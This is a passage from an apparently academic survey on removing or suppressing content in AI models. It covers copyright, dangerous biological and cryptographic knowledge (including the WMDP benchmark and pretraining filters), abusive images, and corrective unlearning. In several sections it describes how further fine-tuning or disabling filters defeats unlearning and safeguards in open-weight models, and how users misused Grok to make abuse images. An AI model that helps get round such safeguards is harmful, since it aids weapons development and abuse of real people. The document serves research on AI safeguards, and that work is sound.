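American copyright law might support such an order. It lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies and the equipment for making them, such as printing plates. *The New York Times*, in its 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, asked for the destruction of every model that incorporates its articles. To grant that request, a court would have to find that training infringed and that a model counts as a copy or something like a plate. Courts in Munich and London have disagreed about whether a model can be a copy of the works it was trained on.

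Even then, destroying the model would usually be out of proportion to one author's loss. Everalbum built its models largely from its customers' faces, so most of what it had to give up came from the misuse, whereas a novel is one of millions of documents in a language model's training data. Destroying the language model would also waste what it learned from public domain works and from publishers the owner had paid, and every user would lose access to it. The case for destruction is stronger when unlawful material makes up most of the data, or when the owner copied deliberately and could easily pay any likely damages. Destruction does little good once the owner has released the model's weights.

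### Stable Diffusion, style and opting out

A model can become worse at imitating an artist even if the artist's work has not been removed. In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2.0 of its image generator, which it had retrained without explicit pictures. Users found that the new version was also much worse at imitating living artists such as Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator. The company had not removed the artists' work, though many users assumed it had. Stability AI said that the change came from a new text encoder, the component that turns the words of a prompt into numbers the image model can use. The new encoder was worse at representing the meaning of "in the style of Greg Rutkowski".

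Artists who objected to the imitations were better off, at least for a while, but those who objected to the copying were not, because the pictures were still in the training data. The model was open-weight, and users later shared an add-on that restored Rutkowski's style.

The contrast between the two kinds of target is awkward for the company because it was already paying to retrain and could have dropped known artists' pictures in the same run at little extra cost. But removal would not have given artists everything they wanted, because copyright does not protect style and a model can learn a style from lawful imitations. CommonCanvas similarly learned Mickey Mouse's appearance from holiday photographs.

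Stability AI agreed to leave out of Stable Diffusion 3's training data any pictures whose owners opted out through a service called Spawning, and by March 2023 the list covered about 80 million images. Similarly, the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for computer analysis, unless the copyright owner has expressly reserved that right. Like other data filtering, an opt-out doesn't change models that have already been trained. It also puts the work on the artist, who has to know about the training, find the right form and hope that nobody has posted a copy elsewhere.

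### Is training a kind of reading?

Model owners reply that learning is not copying. A crime writer may have read hundreds of crime novels, some of them borrowed, and nobody asks her to forget them before she writes her own. Alsup accepted a version of this argument, comparing the authors' complaint about competing books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competitors.

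The reply is right that copyright has never given authors control over what readers learn. It describes training less well, because the company makes complete copies of the books before the model learns anything. Bogen and colleagues note that American courts have excused such intermediate copies in the most similar earlier cases, so the copying may well be lawful. The reply also fails for passages that a model has memorized and can recite.

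Another reason Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren is that a child who learns to write becomes one more writer, while one person with a model can produce an enormous number of competing books with very little effort. The two judges mainly disagree about whether copyright should prevent this harm, since the competing books may not contain a single sentence from the originals.

If Chhabria is right about the harm, removal is a poor remedy. After an owner removes one romance novelist's books from its model, the model can still write romances because it also learned from thousands of other authors, and her sales suffer as much as before. She would benefit only if most romance novelists withdrew together. Chhabria expected that companies would generally have to pay.

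### Payment in place of removal

Many companies already pay to train on copyrighted works. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, lists examples in a brief supporting the plaintiffs in the New York litigation against OpenAI: OpenAI has agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer, Amazon with *The New York Times*, and Stability AI with the record companies Universal and Warner. The group argues that a market for training licenses exists, and that a company harms this market when it trains without paying.

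Alsup and Chhabria both thought this argument circular when authors made it in their courts. An author loses a fee only if the law entitled her to charge one, which is the question the court has to decide. Bibas disagreed in the Ross case, where he held that harm to even a potential market for training data was enough, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports. The argument is circular, but that is a problem for fair use doctrine more than for ethics, because someone can think companies ought to pay for useful work whether or not a market exists.

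Paying authors instead of removing their work suits the many who would have agreed to a fair price. It also spares the model's owner the cost of retraining and leaves the model intact for everyone else. But it does not settle the complaint about outputs, because permission to train on a novel does not include permission to distribute chapters of it. Nor does it satisfy an author who would have refused any price, since a payment she cannot decline lets anyone use her work for a fee.

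Before training, a developer can easily leave that author's novel out of the millions in the data. Afterward, the current model will keep whatever it learned from the book. This is why some musicians' advocates tell artists to settle permission first. In *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, Houghton (2026) quotes Chris Castle of the site MusicTechPolicy, who warns that a promise to keep songs out of future training does not prove that an existing model has forgotten them. Houghton advises artists never to give up permission or payment in exchange for a promise to delete the music later.

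## Dangerous knowledge: the claim from public safety

The claim to have dangerous knowledge removed belongs to the people whom an attack might kill or injure. Nobody can name these people in advance, so someone else has to make the request for them, usually a government, a biosecurity researcher or the model owner's own staff. The request isn't based on privacy, authorship or inaccuracy. The laboratory methods for growing a virus, for example, aren't about anyone, nobody owns them, and they are true.

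Defenders of this view hold that knowledge is a legitimate target for removal when having it in a model makes mass harm more likely. Unlike Susan, they have to show a risk of harm. To justify removing virology, for example, they need evidence that the model would help an attacker. Without that evidence, removal may protect nobody while depriving other users of the virology.

European law gives such requests some support. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane explain in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) that the EU's AI Act requires companies to mitigate the "systemic risk" of their most powerful general-purpose models. The first draft of the Act's code of practice counted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as systemic. However, a company might mitigate these risks with filters instead of removal.

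### Information hazards

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information that could cause harm, or help someone cause it, spreads or might spread. The paper sorts these hazards partly by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all that a well-prepared team needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a fact that is already public.

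Attention hazards matter most for language models, because they weaken the common reply that the information is on the internet anyway. Bostrom argues that a person who wants to do harm has countless possible methods and must search for a promising one. A model that compares the methods shortens the search, even if every fact it uses is in a public library.

Trying to conceal information can have the same effect. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If a model owner published a list of the papers it had filtered out for safety, an attacker could use that list to decide what to read.

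Bostrom thought the best response to dangerous information is often to do nothing, and he quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets exaggerate the danger of publication because secrecy is the source of their power. Bostrom's catalogue shows that true information can do harm, but he left open how to weigh that harm against the benefits.

### Weighing the harm against the loss

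One way to weigh them is to say that an owner should remove a target if

Δp × H > B + C.

Here Δp is the probability of a catastrophe if the model keeps the knowledge minus the probability if the owner removes it. H is the size of the harm, B is the value of the good uses people would lose, and C is the cost of removal.

Suppose an owner is deciding whether to remove a set of papers about a dangerous virus from a model. The numbers here are invented. An attack would kill a million people, so at $10 million per life, H is $10 trillion. Over the years the model is in use, the chance of an attack is 3 in 100,000 if it keeps the papers' contents and 2 in 100,000 if it does not. Δp is therefore 1 in 100,000, and removal would prevent $100 million in expected harm. Removal would cost $10 million, and vaccine researchers and other users would lose help worth $30 million. The expected harm prevented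 is larger than the $40 million total, so the owner should remove the papers.

Now suppose the same papers are free online and easy to find. Removing them from the model would delay an attacker by only an afternoon of searching, so it would lower the chance of an attack from 3 in 100,000 to 2.9 in 100,000. Δp is now 1 in a million, and the expected harm prevented is $10 million. Public availability also lowers B, since vaccine researchers can look the papers up too. But even if B falls to $3 million, the total cost is $13 million, because removal is as expensive as before. That is more than the harm prevented, so the owner should leave the papers in, even though the virus is just as deadly.

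Nobody can observe the difference between 3 and 2.9 in 100,000. The answer is just as sensitive to H: if an attack would kill ten million people instead of one million, even the freely available papers are worth removing. An advocate who can choose H freely could justify removing almost anything, so the test is useful only when there is some evidence about Δp.

The owner should also compare removal with the next best precaution. If the owner already filters the model's answers, removal can prevent only the attacks that would get past the filter. Removal therefore usually adds more protection to an open-weight model, which users can run without any filter.

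### The WMDP benchmark

In 2024 a group led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which tests models for dangerous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be an information hazard, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about closely related material and left out the most sensitive items. They reasoned that a model that knows little about the related material probably knows little about the hazard itself.

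The group also introduced an unlearning method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. The method lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from about 64 percent to 31 percent, where random guessing gives 25 percent. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by about one point. Other researchers soon found ways to recover much of what such methods suppress.

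WMDP gave researchers a shared target, but a model's score on it is a weak measure of danger. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that a program that always picks the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. Bogen and colleagues add that a multiple-choice test can't show what a model would work out in an open conversation with a user who supplies some of the missing information.

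### Leaving the knowledge out of training

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, wanted a safeguard for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to defeat safeguards that developers add after the main training. The team tested whether a model that had never learned the dangerous material would be harder to corrupt.

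The researchers used a language model to list key terms from the 24,453 biology papers in WMDP's forget set. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strong filter deleted all the flagged documents, which made up about 8 percent of the main dataset and 9 percent of the smaller dataset for the final stage of training. A milder version filtered the main dataset the same way, but ran the flagged documents from the final stage through a classifier, a small model trained to tell worrying papers from ordinary biology. It classified many of them as ordinary, so this version deleted only about 5 percent of the final dataset. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training. The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters.

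The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the harder of two versions of the WMDP biology test, and the team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then trained the models on the forget set for 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those safeguards but did not restore the biology knowledge in the filtered models.

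The filtered models could still answer well when the team put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. A safeguard added after training helped against this, but no combination of defenses withstood further training and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness may matter less than it seems when a search tool provides the passage, because a person could read the search results without the model.

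The results may also carry over less well to larger, more capable models, which might work out more of what the filter removed. The team stopped training its unfiltered model once it got half the WMDP biology questions right, so these were weak models even for 2025. The results apply to facts and not to tendencies, since similar filtering has not reliably stopped models from producing abusive text. The team suspects this is because precise scientific facts come from few documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency almost anywhere.

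Anthropic described a similar experiment in August 2025. Its researchers scored training documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, deleted the highest-scoring ones and trained new models. This cut the models' margin over random guessing on a test of such knowledge by about a third, so most of the measured knowledge remained. There was no significant loss on the other tests. Several companies have mentioned filtering the data for models they released, but O'Brien and colleagues complain that none explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. Caution is a good reason for some of this silence, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld their own set of deleted documents for that reason.

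### What a model adds for a novice

Most evidence about Δp comes from tests on computers, where AI helps a great deal. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models answered over 17 percent of the biology questions correctly, while those with only the internet answered about 5 percent correctly. On one coding task, novices averaged 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without. However, the two groups did about equally well on a test of long written answers about virology.

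*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, they attempted five tasks resembling the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off.

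Five people without AI (6.6 percent) and four with it (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the group without AI, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

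The comparison group suits the inequality well because it had full access to the public internet, so the difference between the groups measures what a model adds to information already available. This difference is also a rough upper limit on what removal could achieve, since a model without the dangerous knowledge would still help with ordinary laboratory work.

In the first invented example, the chance of an attack was 2 in 100,000 if the owner removed the papers. If keeping them multiplied that chance by 1.4, it would add $80 million in expected harm, twice the cost of removing them. The added harm would equal the cost at a multiple of 1.2, and the trial's plausible range includes values above and below this. The benefit to novices that Hong and colleagues call "modest" could therefore be enough to justify removal. This assumes that success at a laboratory task translates directly into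 attacks, which is doubtful because an attacker also has to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, and the trial included neither step.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to succeed. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill at using them would both improve. The models in the trial are now well over a year old.

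The trial also raises doubts about whether text is the right target. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because much laboratory work is easier to learn by watching someone do it. If novices fail because they lack manual skill, deleting papers from a model's training data will not remove much of the danger.

The companies whose models the participants used had been more cautious. As O'Brien and colleagues record, Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. OpenAI decided to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and did the same for GPT-5 that August. These statements are compatible with the trial, since a small experiment can miss a danger that a company can't rule out. But they don't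 provide an estimate of Δp either. They are a better justification for precautions such as filters, which a company can relax when better evidence arrives, than for removal, which it can reverse only by further training.

### School chemistry and the choice of a line

An estimate of Δp applies to a particular set of documents, and someone has to choose the set. By the inequality, high-school chemistry should clearly stay in the model, even though a model can use it to work out the formulas of some poisons. If an owner removed the whole subject, students, nurses and water engineers would lose a great deal. Attackers could still learn the chemistry from a textbook, and they would need more than a formula to produce a poison.

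Some documents are dangerous enough to remove individually. Bogen and colleagues suggest the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example. The few scientists who need it can get it elsewhere, so the owner of a general chatbot gives up little by leaving it out.

Most cases are harder than these two. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who has a recipe for a toxic molecule and lacks only one piece of information, such as the details of a reaction that is innocuous by itself. A model that explained the reaction would complete the recipe, but the same explanation might help a chemist develop a drug. No reviewer could flag a document about the reaction in advance, because the danger depends on what else the user knows.

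Reviewing documents one at a time can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose five papers describe the same dangerous method. Deleting any one of them achieves nothing, because the model can learn the method from the other four, so a reviewer who applies the inequality to each paper separately will keep them all. Yet deleting all five might easily be justified. If two papers are dangerous only in combination, the reviewer may instead delete both, when the owner needs to delete only one and can keep whichever is more useful.

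In practice, researchers have drawn lines that a program can apply. O'Brien and colleagues took WMDP as their target and said explicitly that they were not addressing where the boundary should be. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model released in 2025 that reads and writes DNA sequences, used a biological category. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals, plants and fungi. The model predicted those viruses' sequences poorly, although other researchers later recovered some of the ability by training it on viral genomes.

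This line is much clearer than one around "dangerous biology", because databases already record which organisms a virus infects. But it also excludes many viruses that could never cause a pandemic, including plant viruses that matter to crop scientists. The developers gave up more benefits to get a rule they could apply consistently. That choice is reasonable for an open-weight model, which they could not recall.

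Owners of closed models can reduce that loss. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving dual-use papers out of training and keeping them in a separate database that the model may consult only for users the owner trusts. A vaccine researcher would then keep most of the papers' benefit, and a mistake about which papers to exclude would do less harm, though the owner would still have to decide whom to trust.

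### Weaknesses that a model finds for itself

Filtering can only remove dangerous knowledge that is in the training data, and AI models have helped to discover some that was not. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies had reported them to the US government and did not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

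*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them paused. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, has disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

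Removal is hard to define here. If no training document described the weaknesses, the forget set is empty, as it was for ChatGPT's false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had committed murder. An owner could remove the mathematics that led the model to the discovery, but this would repeat the school chemistry problem on a larger scale. It would also deprive defenders of a way to find weaknesses before attackers do.

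Once a model has found a weakness, its owner can keep the proofs, logs and reports about it out of the next model's training data. This is worth doing, but it does not stop the next model from finding the weakness again, perhaps more quickly. The companies' own precautions mostly concern people. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they have restricted access to the research, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. The companies also said they were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, which is a form of suppression.

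Anthropic had treated earlier discoveries differently. In July 2026 it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a shortened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The earlier and later cases involve the same kind of knowledge, and the difference in treatment makes sense if the decision depends on how much harm disclosure could do.

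Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, favors careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, so a pause would leave people relying on systems whose faults somebody else may find first. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she does not think the findings show that current encryption is failing, but she wants organizations to adopt defenses they can change quickly.

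In terms of the inequality, Goldwasser argues that Δp is small and shrinking. If a rival's model will find the same weakness next year, removing knowledge of it from one American model delays an attack by a year at most. A year's delay could still be valuable, because the harm is shrinking too. The US government has called for a faster move to newer encryption standards that the weaknesses do not affect, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Once most systems have moved, the knowledge will be nearly harmless and there will be little reason to withhold it.

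Kantrowitz's suspicion of secrecy applies here too, since an agency that breaks codes has its own reasons to keep a weakness secret. But the NSA publicly urged organizations to replace the vulnerable systems, which it is unlikely to have done if it only wanted to exploit them.

The argument for continued research is weaker in biology. A company can replace its encryption within months of learning about a weakness, but a new vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution before it protects many people. Knowledge that helps someone make a deadly virus can therefore remain dangerous for much longer, so a model's owner has more reason to keep it out of the model, even if somebody else will eventually discover it.

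## Abusive images and likenesses

Making a sexual image of a child, or of a real adult who never agreed to it, is itself a wrong, whereas an explanation of how to grow a virus harms nobody until somebody acts on it. People who ask a model's owner to prevent such images therefore don't have to estimate the chance of a later attack, and their request has wider support than any other kind.

The usual reasons for keeping material in a model do not apply to abusive images. Voters may need to know that a minister took bribes, but a fabricated sexual picture of the minister gives them no true information. Historians and scientists can do their work without such pictures. Unlike a virology paper, an abusive image has no good use that would excuse making it.

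Some philosophers have asked whether fabricating a sexual image of someone is wrong in itself. Most people think that a private sexual fantasy about an acquaintance wrongs nobody, and in 2020 Carl Öhman asked why a fabricated video that its maker never shows to anyone should be different. He answered that one video considered alone may not differ, but that the practice as a whole helps keep women in a lower social position. A model's owner can act without settling this question, because an owner with millions of users can't assume that all of them will keep their images private.

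Images of children who don't exist are a harder case. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" images, partly because no child was harmed in making them. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues list other harms in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025): such images may hinder investigations of real abuse and make people less sensitive to it. These are claims about the images' consequences, so they need evidence in a way that a real child's complaint does not.

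### What Stanford found in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of about 5.8 billion links to online pictures with captions. The German nonprofit LAION published it for training image models, and the developers of Stable Diffusion used parts of it. Thiel (2023) searched the index for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, child protection groups keep digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so the researchers could look for matches without viewing the pictures. The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them (404 Media), or about one for every 5.8 million links in the index.

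*Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that researchers had until then thought models made abusive images only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. The Stanford group thought the illegal pictures probably contributed too, though how much is uncertain because there were so few of them.

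The argument for removing abusive images of children rests on the real child shown in each one. An article in the AI Incident Database argues that even harmless uses of a model trained on these images victimize those children again. Filtering the model's outputs would not answer this objection, because the model would still have been trained on the images. Aslam and colleagues suggest that some people may deserve a model that never learned about them at all, and these children seem to have as strong a claim to one as anyone.

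LAION withdrew the index just before the Stanford report came out and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared the index with more than 16 million fingerprints and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. It calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links probably no longer work, but the figure covers only images that child protection groups already knew about. A link that was dead in 2024 may also have worked when a developer downloaded the pictures two years earlier, so dead links are weak evidence that existing models were not trained on these images.

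LAION also deleted about 65 million other links, 1.1 percent of the index, because an automatic detector rated the pictures as almost certainly explicit and a keyword search found suspicious text. A stricter version leaves out 176 million. These extra deletions help conceal the 2,236 illegal links, because a published list of them would have shown abusers where to look. Anyone with an old copy of the index can delete every link that is missing from the new one without learning which of them led to abuse.

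### Removing lawful pictures to prevent unlawful ones

Deleting every illegal picture would not be enough, because a model that has learned about children and about adult nudity from separate, lawful pictures may be able to combine the two. Creţu and colleagues conclude that an owner has to remove at least one of these categories. An early image model whose developers had removed all pictures of people could not produce abusive images in response to prompts, but it also could not draw people at all.

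Stability AI chose to remove nudity when it retrained Stable Diffusion for version 2.0, a year before the Stanford report. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW", meaning sexual content, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. The company used LAION's detector, which scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be explicit. A Microsoft-hosted description of one version of the model gives the cutoff as 0.1. LAION's stricter index uses 0.45, so Stability AI also discarded many pictures that the detector scored as probably harmless.

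Users noticed the loss. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder to get good pictures of people. One user quoted by Creative Bloq complained that the detector reacted to "every other classical painting". Within weeks the company trained the model further with a looser filter that still excluded adult content, and it reported better anatomy and hands. The damage therefore seems to have come more from an overcautious filter than from the absence of nudity.

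Even if the filter works perfectly, it prevents some lawful uses. Art students draw nudes, medical illustrators need accurate bodies, and some adults want erotic pictures of imaginary adults. Critics called the change censorship and compared the model to a paintbrush, which people are free to use for any picture. Mostaque replied that the critics could restore the model's ability to make explicit pictures by training it further. This is a poor defense of the policy, because abusers can also train it further.

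A better objection comes from the Supreme Court's 2002 decision, which held that a government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. That limits what American legislators can demand, but a company may still choose its own training data. Leaving out lawful material seems reasonable for an open-weight model, but an owner that can filter its model's outputs has less reason to impose that loss on everyone.

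### Removing pictures of children instead

Thorn, a child protection organization, and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of automatically detecting children in pictures, and the best found 94 percent of the children. In a dataset of billions of pictures, it would still miss millions of pictures of children.

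The team then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons they could not test for abuse images, so they tested for a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

The researchers measured protection by the smallest n that brings this chance to 95 percent. An owner would want n to be large enough that nobody would keep trying, but it was at most 12 for the filtered models. The children in these models' pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Further training removed nearly all of the protection, and a separate test with a cartoon character suggested that this would happen even if the filter had missed nothing. The researchers conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to closed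 models and none to open-weight ones.

The substitute also leaves some doubt, since a model might combine children with glasses more easily than with other things. A model's owner has the same problem when checking its own removal, because a direct test would be a crime in many countries. In November 2025 the British government proposed to let authorized testers check whether models can generate child abuse images.

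Filtering out children had side effects too. One filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures included children. When the researchers asked for a "woman" or a "mother", filtered models tended to draw younger women. A standard measure of overall image quality hardly changed, so an owner who relied on it would have missed these side effects.

*Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) reports that its method for suppressing nudity in existing models cut the number of exposed body parts in a set of test images from 1,234 to 180, but somewhat reduced overall quality. A gentler setting left 224 and reduced quality less. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) reports almost complete suppression and slightly better overall quality than the original model. But a general quality score could easily fail to show that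 a model had become bad at drawing swimmers or breastfeeding mothers.

Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out images of children partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". However, removing children does not protect a woman whose colleague wants a fake nude of her. Removing nudity gives some protection to both children and adults, which is a good reason to prefer it when a model's owner can remove only one.

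### Copies that nobody can recall

Stable Diffusion 2.0 did not replace the versions already on people's computers. The Stanford report called an older version the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. "We can't take that back", Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero. A case study published by the Partnership on AI (2024) found that abusers still favored models built on that older version.

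Thiel wanted reputable websites to stop offering the old version. Runway, which had posted it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, took it down in August 2024, days after a researcher asked why it was still there, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway described this as planned housekeeping. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn has suggested giving abusive models fingerprints, as child protection groups already do with images, so that websites can recognize and remove copies. Such measures make the model harder to find, but they can't remove copies from people's own computers.

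### Grok and the laws of 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the image generator of its chatbot, Grok, on its own servers and can change it at any time. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Musk's social network X could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that this produced at least 23,000 abuse images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this number from a sample, so it is better read as an estimate than as a minimum.

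X first said it would punish users who made illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). It later restricted the editing of real people's pictures. In June, however, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. The British communications regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations. Vergnolle blames neglect more than technical difficulty. By one account, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and X's official risk reports never assessed Grok.

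Removing training data would not have helped the people in the photographs. In July, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If xAI had deleted every picture of Asato from its training data, a user could still have uploaded a new one. She needs xAI to control the ability to change what a photographed person is wearing. Clothing shops use that ability lawfully every day, so she is right to ask for a safeguard on its use.

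Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has similarly banned AI systems that make abuse images of children, or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the ban applies to a provider if such images are the system's purpose. It also applies if the provider lacks adequate safeguards and the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no "significant technical modification". Fines for large companies can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

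An owner can therefore comply through suppression. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, mentions abuse detection as one acceptable safeguard. Compliance through suppression is harder for owners of open-weight models, because the law requires safeguards to prevent abuse "reliably" and any user can switch theirs off. The ban may push these owners to filter their training data, although Creţu's team found that filtering doesn't withstand further training either. Much will depend on whether regulators count such training as a significant modification.

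A day after the EU's ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law by, but websites that exist to make these images are unlikely to install safeguards voluntarily. Other laws penalize the user or require the image to be removed. Since early 2026, it has been an offense in Britain to create an intimate image of an adult without consent. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act of 2025 has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

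### Actors, estates and Sora

The usual defenses apply when the image isn't sexual. OpenAI released the second version of Sora, its video generator, in September 2025. Living people were supposed to appear only with their consent, but users could freely depict historical figures. Zelda Williams soon asked people to stop sending her videos of her late father, the comedian Robin Williams. In October, after users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused depictions of him at his estate's request. It also said that representatives of recently deceased public figures could ask it to block those figures' likenesses. The actor Bryan Cranston complained to his union that Sora had reproduced his face and voice without permission. OpenAI expressed regret and strengthened its safeguards.

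Cranston's claim is strong because he is alive, he earns his living with his face and voice, and a realistic video can make him appear to say things he never said. It is weaker than Asato's because a satirist may have good reason to imitate a famous person but has no comparable reason to create a nude image of one.

King's estate has a harder case. A cruel video can hurt his children, and some American states give heirs commercial rights over a dead person's likeness. But King is also part of American history, and a veto over any depiction would let his heirs block critical ones. OpenAI acknowledged the free speech interest in depicting historical figures, but decided that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likenesses. That control goes too far for a documentary or an obvious parody, though it is easier to defend for a realistic video that viewers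 might mistake for old footage.

Neither request required OpenAI to remove anything from the model's parameters. If OpenAI had removed King from Sora's training data, a teacher could not use the model to illustrate a lesson about the March on Washington, even with the estate's permission. With a block, the estate can still allow a museum to recreate one of his speeches.

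## False and biased content: removal as correction

Some people think a model owner should treat false content the way an encyclopedia's editors treat a wrong date for a battle, which they correct in the next edition whether or not anybody has complained. The claim to a correction belongs to the model's users, who may believe an error and act on it. Dorian asked for removal because a false accusation damaged him, but a wrong date is worth correcting even if it has damaged nobody.

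European law gives this view some support. Marino and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be accurate enough for their purpose, and that an owner might meet this requirement by removing mislabeled or outdated training data, without having to prove that every trace is gone.

### Corrective unlearning

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, gave this kind of removal its name. They imagine a developer who discovers, after training a model, that someone has tampered with the data or labeled part of it wrongly. The developer can check only a sample, so it finds only a fraction α of the bad examples:

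α = |F| / |M|.

M is all the bad data, and F, the forget set, is the part the developer has found. A method succeeds if it makes the model accurate again on the inputs the bad data affected, without making it less accurate on others.

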